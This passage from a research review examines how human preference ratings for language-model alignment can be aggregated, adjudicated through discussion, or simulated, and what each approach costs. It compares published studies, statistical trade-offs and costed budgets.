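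Both results could also arise because the flipped labels follow a single model's preferences, which makes them more consistent and easier to learn. A judge with similar preferences would then favour the resulting model, even if the original raters had different preferences and made no mistakes. Asking a few raters to discuss a sample of the flipped pairs would help settle this, because they could say whether each original choice was a mistake or had a reason behind it.

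### Keeping the votes that lost

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues compared ways of combining conflicting ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 responses to prompts about gender. About three people scored each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as toxicity. Their scores for the same response differed about 85% of the time.

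The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, combining the ratings in five ways. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of what the models wrote, and its scores agreed with human experts' scores 85% of the time.

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Change in toxicity after training |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
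| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Kept one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Used only responses that everyone rated the same | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 50% better than a majority vote. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information, and that majority votes and consensus suppress minority views. Their data support only part of this, because keeping every rating also means training on about three times as many ratings, and requiring full agreement would leave fewer than 300 of the 1,761 responses. The weak result for consensus could therefore come from having so little data.

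Comparing averaging with majority vote is a fairer test, since both produce one number per response. Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating and clearly better than majority vote. If two people rate a response 2 and a third rates it 5, the majority vote is 2 and the average is 3, which reflects some of the third person's concern. But with three raters and five possible scores, many responses have no majority, and how researchers handle those cases could also affect the result.

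"Consensus" here means that people independently gave the same score, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of agreement reached through discussion. Toxicity is also only one measure of quality, and a model can lower it by avoiding sensitive topics.

Who gave the ratings also mattered, but less than how the ratings were combined. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's, while the difference between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084. Agreement within each demographic group was low, so a single woman's rating would be a poor guide to women's views in general.

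### A lottery without a discussion

Mini-publics usually combine selection by lottery with discussion. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) uses only the lottery. It applies its method, Democratic Preference Optimization, to PRISM, whose raters reported their age, religion, education and other characteristics.

The researchers set quotas so that a panel of 145 raters would resemble American adults on seven characteristics. Many different panels could meet the quotas, so they chose among them with a lottery designed to give the rater least likely to be selected as high a chance as possible. They drew one panel and trained a model on its members' choices alone. They trained another model on everyone's choices, weighting each rater by their chance of selection.

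A small invented case shows how the weights work. A pool contains 80 graduates and 20 people without a degree, and a panel of ten must have five of each. A graduate has a 5/80 chance of selection and a non-graduate a 5/20 chance, so each non-graduate's choices count four times as much. If L_i is the average penalty on rater i's choices, π_i is that rater's chance of selection and k is the size of the panel, the weighted training penalty is

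(1/k) × Σ π_i L_i

Sana and colleagues prove that this equals the average penalty over all the panels the lottery could draw. Weighting therefore represents the population as well as a typical panel does, while using everyone's data.

For the test, they used the constitution that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had built from public votes. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each of 75 principles, and then ranked the models' answers five times in random order. These are the results for models with 8 billion parameters:

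| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of PRISM | 1,394 | 57,750 | Baseline |
| All of PRISM, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | Beat the baseline 52.0% of the time |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | Lost to the lottery panel 57.6% of the time |
| Lottery panel | 145 | 5,737 | Beat the baseline 61.8% of the time |

Representation may not be the reason the model trained on a tenth of the data won. If it were, weighting should have helped about as much as drawing a panel, and it helped far less. Also, the smaller a model's training set was, the higher it ranked. All the models received the same number of updates, so training went through the panel's data about 20 times and the full data twice. The researchers retrained the models with smaller training sets for fewer steps and got the same ranking with slightly smaller differences. That makes extra training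 a less likely explanation, but this panel may still have done well by chance. Training on several panels would help settle the question.

The comparison between the two models trained on all of PRISM is fairer, because both used the same choices. The weighted method still changed two things at once, because it also stopped people who had made many comparisons from counting more than people who had made few. The panel matched American demographics, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States. A language model judged the results, so the comparison did not measure whether the public preferred them.

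### Models trained on written principles

In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on the public constitution using Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model, rather than a person, chooses which of two responses better fits a principle. Huang and colleagues also trained a model on the company's standard constitution, keeping everything else the same, including the human ratings of helpfulness.

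The public and standard models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them equally helpful. On harmlessness, the standard model scored 22 points higher on the Elo scale, a version of the Bradley–Terry scale used in chess. The difference was only just significant and corresponds to winning 53% of comparisons. It is also unclear which model the difference favours, because the score is labelled "harmlessness" in the paper's text and "harmfulness" in its table.

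The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the improvement was relatively large for disability. This fits the public constitution, which includes a principle that responses should suit people with disabilities. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model gave the reasons scientists accept that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

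In a test of how closely the models' answers matched Americans' political opinions, the public model surprisingly scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public's demand for impartiality, which made the model more likely to decline to give an opinion. People evidently don't always want a model to share their views, so training on their individual choices about political answers might produce a different model from training on rules proposed by the same people.

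The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas, which may explain why the models were so similar. The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its principles. Because they compared two sets of principles, their results don't show how principles compare with single ratings.

Principles can also come from the reasons that individual raters write down. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the HelpSteer2 data. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase this in English. A longer response says it doesn't understand "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. The raters preferred the longer one because they found the request for English dismissive. Someone who saw only their choice might conclude that they wanted more detail.

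Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, has a language model turn such reasons into general principles. Software groups similar principles, the language model summarises each group, and the method keeps the principles that best predict the raters' choices. The researchers added principles from PRISM's survey, in which people had described how AI should behave in general. They compared the resulting ten principles with ten that an older method had inferred from choices alone.

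Of 51 people who read both lists, 41 personally preferred the new one. But when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they saw little difference. The researchers then trained a small model on each list. The models did almost equally well on tests of knowledge and social bias. The researchers also gave them 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses and classified the responses themselves. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of responses from the model trained on the new list and 37% from the other.

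The raters' reasons may have contributed little to the improvement in safety. Words related to safety appeared in only 2.5% of the reasons in HelpSteer2, compared with 10.7% of the survey answers in PRISM. Raters comparing two harmless responses have no need to mention danger, whereas people asked what an AI should never do think of it immediately. If the reasons did contribute little, a developer might get much of the benefit by asking a general question alongside the comparisons.

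No discussion took place at any stage. The raters never saw the finished wording, so Bell and colleagues regard their principles as candidates that the people affected should still discuss and ratify. This would be a sensible use of a group's time, because its members could look for exceptions and conflicts in ten sentences instead of judging ten thousand pairs.

### Reference labels settled by discussion

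In training, a reward model can average out many mistakes, but a wrong reference label in a test set penalises every model that gives the right answer. Suppose a test has two possible answers per item, a model is right with probability a, and the reference labels are right with probability r. If their mistakes are independent, the model's measured score is

a × r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If 77% of the labels are correct, a perfect model scores 77%. Models that are actually right 90% and 80% of the time score 71.6% and 66.2%, so the difference between them shrinks from 10 points to about 5. Adding test items would reduce the random error in these scores but would not remove this bias.

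Medical researchers often settle reference labels by discussion, which they call adjudication. In *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, Krause and colleagues (2018) had three retinal specialists grade photographs of eyes separately and then discuss their differences until they agreed. Compared with the agreed grades, majority votes often missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are an early sign of diabetic retinopathy. In a discussion, a specialist who sees one can show it to the other two.

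The researchers also used a small set of adjudicated images to tune their algorithm, and it improved considerably. They had switched to higher-resolution images as well, so the improvement can't be attributed to the better labels alone. The result still suggests using expensive discussions for the few labels that guide many decisions, and cheaper ratings for most of the training data.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, used discussion to check GPT-4o as a rater. GPT-4o's task was to estimate how much logical reasoning, specialist knowledge or other ability a test question demands, on 18 scales from 0 to 5. Five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items, with three people rating each item. They then held what they call a Delphi meeting, although the original Delphi method avoids meetings. If an item's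 highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart, they discussed it until they agreed. Otherwise, they took the majority vote.

The discussions showed why people had disagreed. Some had misread a term or lacked the knowledge to judge a difficult question, and others came from cultures where different things count as everyday knowledge. A few couldn't explain their ratings afterwards, perhaps because they were tired when they gave them. Zhou and colleagues say the meetings reduced these individual biases, but they had no independent standard to test this against. The claim is plausible for misread terms but less so for missing knowledge.

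### Why agreement after discussion isn't reliability

Zhou and colleagues sensibly measured agreement before the meeting. They used an index called r_WG, which compares the variance of the ratings with what random ratings would produce:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance of random ratings)

On a six-level scale, random ratings have a variance of about 2.92. Three people who rate an item 1, 3 and 3 have a variance of 1.33, which gives an agreement index of 0.54. If they talk and settle on 3, the index rises to 1. It would also be 1 if they had settled on a rating of 1, or if two of them had given in just to finish sooner. Because the procedure requires agreement, a high index afterwards is not evidence that the rating is sound.

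The same is true when raters only see each other's answers. Two people who judge pairs independently, and are each right 70% of the time, agree on 58% of them. If they settle every disagreement by tossing a coin, they will agree on all of them and still be right 70% of the time. A developer who then reported "100% agreement" would be giving no evidence that the labels were accurate.

Reliability means getting the same result when someone repeats the measurement. Checking it requires a second rater who hasn't seen the first rater's answer or, for group verdicts, a second group that hasn't heard the first group's discussion. If two groups each reach the right verdict 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will agree on 68% of items, which is much lower than the agreement within each group.

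Comparisons with a model need similar care. The average index was 0.83 among the human raters before the meeting and 0.86 between the consensus labels and GPT-4o. These figures don't show that GPT-4o agrees with people better than people agree with each other, because the consensus combines three people's judgements and so contains less individual error than any one rating. A fairer comparison would test how well GPT-4o and a fourth person who hadn't attended the meeting each matched the consensus.

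Votes from before and after a discussion also show how much a group verdict depends on which group gave it. In *DELICHESS*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) had people on Prolific solve chess puzzles alone, discuss them in groups and then answer again individually. A chess program rated the moves. The average score rose from 0.473 to 0.552, but results varied widely between groups. Scores improved in 157 of the 321 discussions, stayed the same in 50 and fell in 114. The final answers alone wouldn't show which discussions had helped.

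### More raters or more test items

With a fixed number of ratings, an evaluator can have a few people judge each item or spread the ratings over more items. The better choice depends on the purpose of the test. To estimate how often one model beats another, the uncertainty is roughly

standard error = √( B/N + W/(N × m) )

N is the number of items and m the number of raters per item. B is how much the models' true win rate varies between items, and W is how much raters vary on the same item. Adding raters per item reduces only the term that contains W, while adding items reduces both terms.

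For example, suppose that on half of all items 80% of people prefer model A's response, and on the other half only 40% do. Model A's overall win rate is then 60%, B is 0.04 and W is 0.20. With 1,200 ratings, the options are:

| Raters per item | Items | Standard error of the win rate | Items on which the vote matches the majority of all people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1.4 points | 70% |
| 3 | 400 | 1.6 points | 77% |
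| 5 | 240 | 1.8 points | 81% |
| 15 | 80 | 2.6 points | 89% |

An evaluator who only wants to know which model wins more often should collect one rating per item, as Arena usually does, across 1,200 items. But if the evaluator will later use the labels to test reward models or AI judges, each label has to be right, so it is worth paying for several raters or a discussion of each item.

The table assumes that people rate separately. If five raters discuss each item and always end up agreeing, their five votes on an item count as one observation, however carefully they considered it. Counting them as five would understate the standard error.

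When opinion on an item is divided, a majority label is a poor target even if it correctly records the majority view. If 60% of people prefer A, a reward model that gives A a 60% chance matches opinion exactly, while one that gives it 99% is badly overconfident. The overconfident model scores better against the single label "A", but against the full distribution of votes its average log loss is 1.85, compared with 0.67 for the accurate model. Test sets for contested questions should therefore keep the votes, whether or not people discussed the items.

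### The missing experiment

The most direct test would train the same model once on single ratings and once on judgements given after discussion, but nobody appears to have published one. The closest result is probably the Skywork experiment, in which judgements from better-informed raters produced a better reward model, but those raters worked alone. The *DELICHESS* data have the right form, with 1,057 choices recorded both before and after discussion, but the choices are between chess moves. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which groups assessed AI-generated text, and report that its results varied widely between groups.

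A good experiment would use the same pairs of responses and the same raters in every condition. Raters would choose alone, then either discuss the pair or spend the same time reconsidering it by themselves. Researchers could train separate reward models on the initial choices, the reconsidered choices, the individual votes cast after discussion and the group verdicts. Comparing the models trained on the last two would help show whether any harm came from the discussion or from discarding the individual votes.

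When researchers compare a model trained on judgements from group discussion with one trained on quick individual ratings, the choice of test labels could decide the result, because each kind of label would favour the model trained on it. They would need test items with answers they could verify independently. For matters of taste or value, they would need new judgements from both groups and individuals.

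They should also train a model on additional single ratings. If discussion raised label accuracy from 70% to 80%, each discussed label would be as useful as 2.25 single ratings, by the earlier formula for training data. A model trained on 2.25 times as many single ratings could then learn just as much, unless the discussions had corrected mistakes that most raters share.

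## Cost and scale

If one label from a group discussion can replace 2.25 single ratings, it is worth at most 2.25 times the price of one rating. Discussions usually cost more than that because they occupy several people at once and require all of them to attend.

### What each method costs

The table assumes that raters earn $20 an hour and take three minutes to compare two responses. The other times are also assumptions.

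| Method | Paid time | Pay | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | 3 minutes | $1 per item | Guidelines, training |
| Majority vote of three | 9 minutes | $3 per item | Guidelines, training |
| Informed rating, with five minutes of reading or searching | 8 minutes | $2.67 per item | Finding or writing the material |
| Three raters who write reasons and read one another's | 24 minutes | $8 per item | Delay between rounds |
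| Three raters who talk for nine minutes | 36 minutes | $12 per item | Waiting, dropouts, perhaps a moderator |
| Mini-public of 100 people over two eight-hour days | 1,600 hours | $32,000 per event | Recruitment, briefing, experts, moderators, venue |

A live discussion can't start until the group is full. If three raters each wait three minutes, a $12 discussion costs $15. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, reduced idle time by giving people individual ratings to do between discussions, but an operator still had to watch a dashboard and put the groups together.

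Dropouts do more damage in group deliberation than in single ratings, because one person leaving can spoil the session for everyone else. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, recruited 1,465 people to discuss policies in groups of three. Of these, 1,253 reached the group-forming stage, and 1,173 were in groups where every member finished. The researchers had to recruit about five people for every four they could use. Larger groups are more likely to lose a member. If each person has a 5% chance of leaving, a group of three stays complete 86% of the time and a group of nine only 63%.

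A moderator who earns $40 an hour adds $6 to the cost of a nine-minute discussion. Briefing material is a fixed cost, so a packet that costs $5,000 to prepare adds 50 cents per item when it is used for 10,000 items, but $5,000 when it is used for a single question. Recruiting a representative group is also expensive up front. The organisers of the South Korean poll on nuclear reactors surveyed 20,000 people to get 471 participants, or about one in 42.

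### Published prices

Lambert's textbook puts the price of one human preference judgement at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10. A judgement by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cost less than a cent.

Prices from research projects are lower, and one project allows a direct comparison between single ratings and group discussion. Chen and Zhang paid workers on Mechanical Turk $5 to rate the similarity of ten word pairs and $7 to rate the toxicity of ten online comments, including a short training task. Each rating therefore cost 50 to 70 cents, and each item, which received five ratings on average, cost $2.50 to $3.50. They also paid 40 people $20 each for an hour of discussion about the same 100 items, which comes to $8 an item before bonuses. Li and colleagues paid each participant $20 an hour for sessions of about half an hour, so a group of three cost roughly $30 for one policy question,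 before bonuses and dropouts.

Large events cost far more per person. Climate Assembly UK, which brought 108 people together over six weekends in 2020, had a budget of £520,000, or about £4,800 per member, from the House of Commons and two charitable foundations. An assembly on this scale makes sense for a rule that a developer will apply millions of times, but not for judging a single pair of responses.

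### A worked budget

Suppose three raters judge each item separately for $1 each, and talk for nine more minutes only if they disagree. If each is right 70% of the time, all three are right on 34.3% of items and all three are wrong on 2.7%. The other 63% are split, and discussing them costs $9 each:

average cost = $3 + 0.63 × $9 = $8.67

If discussion settles 85% of the splits correctly, the accuracy is 0.343 + 0.63 × 0.85, or 88%. Seven independent votes reach 87% for $7, so discussion costs $1.67 more for one extra percentage point. Nine votes reach 90% for $9.

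A fixed number of votes is also wasteful, because the developer pays for a sixth and seventh opinion on items where the first five agreed. Instead, the developer can keep collecting votes until one response leads by three. For every sequence of votes that ends with the right response three ahead, there is a mirror image that ends with the wrong one three ahead, and the first is p³/(1 − p)³ times as likely. The accuracy is therefore

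p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

For p = 0.7, this is 93%, and it takes 6.4 votes on average. On these assumptions, discussion is a poor buy.

The result changes if most raters make the same mistake. In the table below, the second column covers items that each rater gets right only 40% of the time, and the last column covers the earlier mixture of three easy items (80%) for every misleading one (40%).

| Procedure | Right 70% of the time | Right 40% of the time | Mixture |
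|---|---|---|---|
| One vote | 70% for $1 | 40% for $1 | 70% for $1 |
| Seven votes | 87% for $7 | 29% for $7 | 80% for $7 |
| Nine votes | 90% for $9 | 27% for $9 | 80% for $9 |
| Votes until one response leads by three | 93% for $6.41 | 23% for $8.14 | 80% for $5.67 |
| Three votes, with discussion of splits | 88% for $8.67 | 68% for $9.48 | 86% for $7.86 |

The stopping rule that does well in the first column does worst on the misleading items. Discussion raises accuracy on the mixture to 86%, which is higher than voting can reach with any number of votes.

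These figures depend heavily on the assumption that discussion settles 85% of splits correctly. That is optimistic for misleading items, where 60% of the split groups start with a majority for the wrong answer. But discussion would still match seven votes in the mixture if it settled only about half of the splits on misleading items correctly. There is less room for error on ordinary items, where settling 75% of splits correctly would give 82% accuracy, compared with 84% from five votes for $5.

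The length of the discussion affects the cost just as much. Chen and Zhang planned ten discussions and ten individual ratings per hour, which leaves about six minutes for each item. With three minutes of discussion instead of nine, the procedure in the first column would cost $4.89 an item instead of $8.67, making it cheaper than seven votes, but raters might not be able to settle 85% of their disputes in that time.

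Anthropic's early dataset contained about 162,000 comparisons. At $1 each, single ratings for a dataset of that size would cost $162,000. Collecting three votes on each comparison and having raters discuss any splits would cost $1.4 million, and the discussions alone would take about 46,000 hours of raters' time. A developer with that many comparisons can only afford discussion for some of them.

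### Choosing items to discuss

Some disagreements between raters come from careless mistakes that another vote would correct, so an item may not need group discussion just because two people labelled it differently. *Improving Human-Labeled Data through Dynamic Automatic Conflict Resolution* (Sun, Kotek and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure developed at Apple that handles disagreements by collecting extra votes, without discussion. Two people label each item, and if they disagree, the software asks one more person at a time until more than half of the answers match or the votes reach a set maximum.

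The researchers compared this with other procedures by simulating 10,000 items and raters of varying ability:

| Procedure | Ratings per item | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 1.00 | 80.9% |
| Two raters, with an expert if they disagree | 2.34 | 94.0% |
| Five raters | 5.00 | 93.4% |
| Seven raters | 7.00 | 95.4% |
| Dynamic Automatic Conflict Resolution, up to five raters | 2.55 | 94.9% |

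They then used the procedure on 60,000 requests to a commercial voice assistant, such as "Davos local time", which raters had to sort into more than 60 categories. With a minimum of three ratings and a maximum of nine, it needed an average of 3.74 ratings per request. After nine ratings, 5% of requests still had no majority. Raters kept confusing the same few categories with one another on these requests, which careless clicking would not produce. Sun and colleagues concluded that some categories overlapped and some requests really were ambiguous, so they trained the raters further and redefined categories.

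The leftover 5% would be good candidates for discussion. Discussing them at $9 each would add only 45 cents to the average cost of an item.

The method suits a task with 60 categories better than a choice between two responses. Two people who both make a mistake will seldom pick the same wrong category out of 60, so early agreement is a good sign that they are right. In a comparison there is only one wrong answer, so two people who are both wrong will always agree. A third vote also breaks any tie between two responses, so the procedure would stop at three votes whatever maximum the developer had set. With raters who are right 70% of the time, it would give 78% accuracy for $2.42. A developer who wants higher accuracy has to require a bigger lead, as in the budget above.

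Chen and Zhang's workflow, Judgment Sieve, is designed to show why an item is uncertain. Each rater marks the lowest and highest scores that seem acceptable, instead of giving one score. A wide range suggests that the rater finds the item ambiguous. Narrow ranges in different places on the scale suggest that raters are confident but disagree.

The ambiguity of an item is the average width of its ranges. To measure agreement, the researchers take the share of one rater's range that overlaps with another's and subtract the overlap expected if the second range lay at random on the scale, which is roughly its width:

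agreement = (overlap / width of the first range) − width of the second range

Suppose raters mark ranges on a scale from 0 to 1. If two raters mark 0.2–0.4 and 0.3–0.5, half of each range overlaps with the other. Their agreement is this share minus the width of each range, or 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The ranges 0.1–0.9 and 0.2–1.0 overlap much more, but their agreement is only 0.875 − 0.8 = 0.075, because ranges that wide would overlap almost anywhere on the scale. The ranges 0.1–0.3 and 0.7–0.9 don't overlap, so their agreement is 0 − 0.2 = −0.2.

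Raters then get context for the most ambiguous items, such as the comment that an online remark was replying to. Two or three people discuss the most disputed items and write a guideline for later raters to prevent similar disputes. One group that discussed toxicity wrote, "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." Spending $8 on one item is easier to justify because the resulting guideline can influence judgements of many others.

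Context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments among the most ambiguous tenth of items. Guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments among the most disputed tenth. However, a tenth of 50 items is only five, and items picked for extreme scores tend to score less extremely when new raters judge them, even if nothing else has changed. Comparing the two remedies provides a partial check on this effect, because both involved new raters and neither significantly reduced the kind of uncertainty it wasn't designed for.

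Applying a remedy to every item was less successful. Guidelines from discussion brought no significant improvement across the whole set, and average disagreement rose slightly. When Chen and Zhang simulated the targeted procedure, both kinds of uncertainty fell on average, but not significantly, partly because at most a fifth of the items received treatment. Some guidelines also replaced one dispute with another. For example, a rater who is told that a cause-and-effect relationship makes two words more similar still has to decide whether a given pair has that relationship.

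Lower disagreement doesn't mean that the ratings are more accurate. In a training example about comparing the sizes of objects, participants read in the instructions that two opposite guidelines would be equally acceptable. This is fine when the developer only needs consistency, but if raters are standing in for the developer, the developer should check each guideline before using it.

For the pet prompt, a rater who finds both responses acceptable needs to know more about what the user wants. Two raters who are certain of opposite answers might have something to discuss. Both methods miss mistakes that all the raters share, because they send only disputed items to discussion. In the budget above, all three raters are wrong on 22% of the misleading items. To find such items, a developer would also have to send a random sample of the unanimous ones to discussion.

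### Machine help for human groups

Software could do some of a moderator's work. Stanford's online platform for deliberative polls already uses an automated moderator that manages the speaking queue and encourages quiet people to take part. This removes the cost of a moderator for each group, but not the much larger cost of the participants' time.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a more ambitious system, the Habermas Machine, which writes statements that a group can endorse. Participants write down their opinions on a question, and a language model drafts several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system selects the one with the best combined ranking. Participants criticise that draft, and the system revises it. Participants preferred the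 machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and groups also became less divided.

The participants never talk to one another. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, objects that the rankings can't show whether people worked through their differences or the model just found wording that everybody could accept. The narrowing of opinion suggests that more than the wording changed, but people might also move towards a well-written text without understanding the other side any better. Acceptable wording may be enough for a developer that wants a principle most people can live with, but it is a problem if the dispute returns as soon as somebody applies the agreed statement to a particular response.

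Li and colleagues had a chatbot prepare people for a discussion rather than take part in it. Participants read a neutral introduction to a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes. For the next seven minutes, one group talked to a chatbot that asked them what they knew, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. A second group answered similar questions in writing, and a third watched an unrelated video. Participants then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

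A language model scored each message on the Discourse Quality Index, which measures things like whether speakers give reasons and respect counterarguments. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had watched the video and 0.27 higher than groups that had written alone. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start, but not in groups whose members were all on one side of the issue.

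The comparison with written reflection is convincing because both groups spent the same time on similar questions. The scoring is less convincing because the same model, Gemma 4, was used both as the chatbot and to score the discussions. People may have picked up habits of speech from the chatbot that then earned higher scores. Li and colleagues checked the scores against another model's and against people's ratings of 108 messages, which makes this less likely. But they measured the quality of the conversation, and a better conversation doesn't necessarily lead to a better decision.

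A larger share of people revised their opinion before the discussion if they used the chatbot (30%) than if they watched the video (17%), but by the end the average change was about the same in every condition. Paying three people $20 an hour for seven minutes of reflection costs $7. That nearly doubles the cost of a nine-minute discussion about one pair of responses, but adds little to the cost of a day-long event.

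### Simulated deliberation

The largest savings would come from replacing the people with a language model. Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed a way to do this in *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023). Developers would record mini-publics deliberating about questions of value and train a model to imitate them. The model could then simulate a mini-public on any new question. A company that can afford ten real mini-publics could run a million simulated ones, but these could replace real ones only if they reached the conclusions real people would.

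Discussion can improve models' answers to questions that have a right answer. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) adapted the design Navajas had used in Buenos Aires. Each group had three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model first answered alone, then the three exchanged messages of about seven words in a simulated chat room until they agreed.

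In one task, groups of three models estimated the number of plastic disks in a photographed jar. Their answers had a squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the average of the same models' first answers. The models improved less when they only saw each other's numbers than when they talked. In another task, closer to judging model outputs, the models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The groups matched the conference's decisions slightly better than the pooled ratings did. The models also forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup, where the groups did about as well as a betting market that had much more recent information.

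Two further results limit the practical value of these groups. Three copies of the same model gained nothing from talking, so the benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. In three of the four domains, the best single model was more accurate than the groups. The best model was Google's for the disks and the football and Anthropic's for the papers, so a developer would have to test the models on each task to know which to use. A mixed group is a reasonable hedge if there are no reference labels for such a test.

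Results have been much worse on questions of value. Jang and colleagues tried to reproduce the South Korean poll with language models. They built 498 simulated citizens from real respondents' survey records, which included age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. The researchers ran the experiment with six models.

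| Share in favour of resuming construction | Real participants | Simulated citizens, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Before receiving information | 57% | 29–89% |
| After discussion | 59% | 31–49% |

Every model ended with a majority for the side that lost the real poll. The models had information about that result, but giving the plant a fictional name made little difference.

When Jang and colleagues repeated the exercise with agents that couldn't see one another's messages, the final results differed by at most 9 percentage points, although agents in the original debates had often changed position and the debates had looked respectful and well argued. Agents were also less likely to accept an argument from another participant than the same argument with no source. In a related experiment, agents that talked only to themselves scored at least as well on justification and respect as those in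 real exchanges. A high score for discussion quality therefore doesn't prove that participants took one another's arguments into account.

Jang and colleagues gave existing models a description of each citizen, whereas Leike proposed training a model on recorded deliberations. Their results don't rule out his idea, but they show that a developer would need the recordings and would have to test the trained model on real assemblies that were not in its training data.

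Flechtner finds a similar problem in 1,980 runs, each with five agents, covering 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. He measures the distance between participants' answers to the same survey. Among people, the average distance was 18.8 before deliberation and 17.6 afterwards. Among models, it started at about 6.5, roughly a third of the distance among people, and rose slightly.

He also uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which is high when people agree about as much on the policies as they do on the considerations. Real assemblies raised this index by 0.099 on average. Models given detailed instructions on how to deliberate raised it by 0.029. They did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and the index fell on more contested subjects such as begging in Uppsala, Sweden. In a small follow-up, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on real survey answers.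 Their initial answers became more varied than people's, but the index still didn't improve.

Success at estimating quantities doesn't carry over to judging values, because value judgements depend on what people prefer. Suppose that a jar holds 250 disks, and three models guess 180, 260 and 310. Their average is exactly right, whether or not any of them thinks like a person. Now suppose that 70% of people prefer response A to the pet prompt and 30% prefer B. If all three models prefer A, discussion among them won't reveal the 30%, because none of them has that information about people. Even if they had it, a unanimous verdict would hide the minority, and all 600 groups that rated the conference papers reached unanimous verdicts.

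Errors in a simulated public's answers are also harder to catch than errors in an estimate of the number of disks, which anyone can check by counting. Checking a simulated public requires asking real people, and the simulation was meant to avoid that expense. A developer could ask real people a sample of the questions, but the differences between Flechtner's topics suggest that the simulation might still fail on the others.

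Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to collect arguments. The number of distinct reasons their agents gave nearly doubled over the course of a debate, and most agents gave reasons for both sides. Organisers could use such debates to draft briefing material cheaply, then ask people from each side what is missing before human raters read it.
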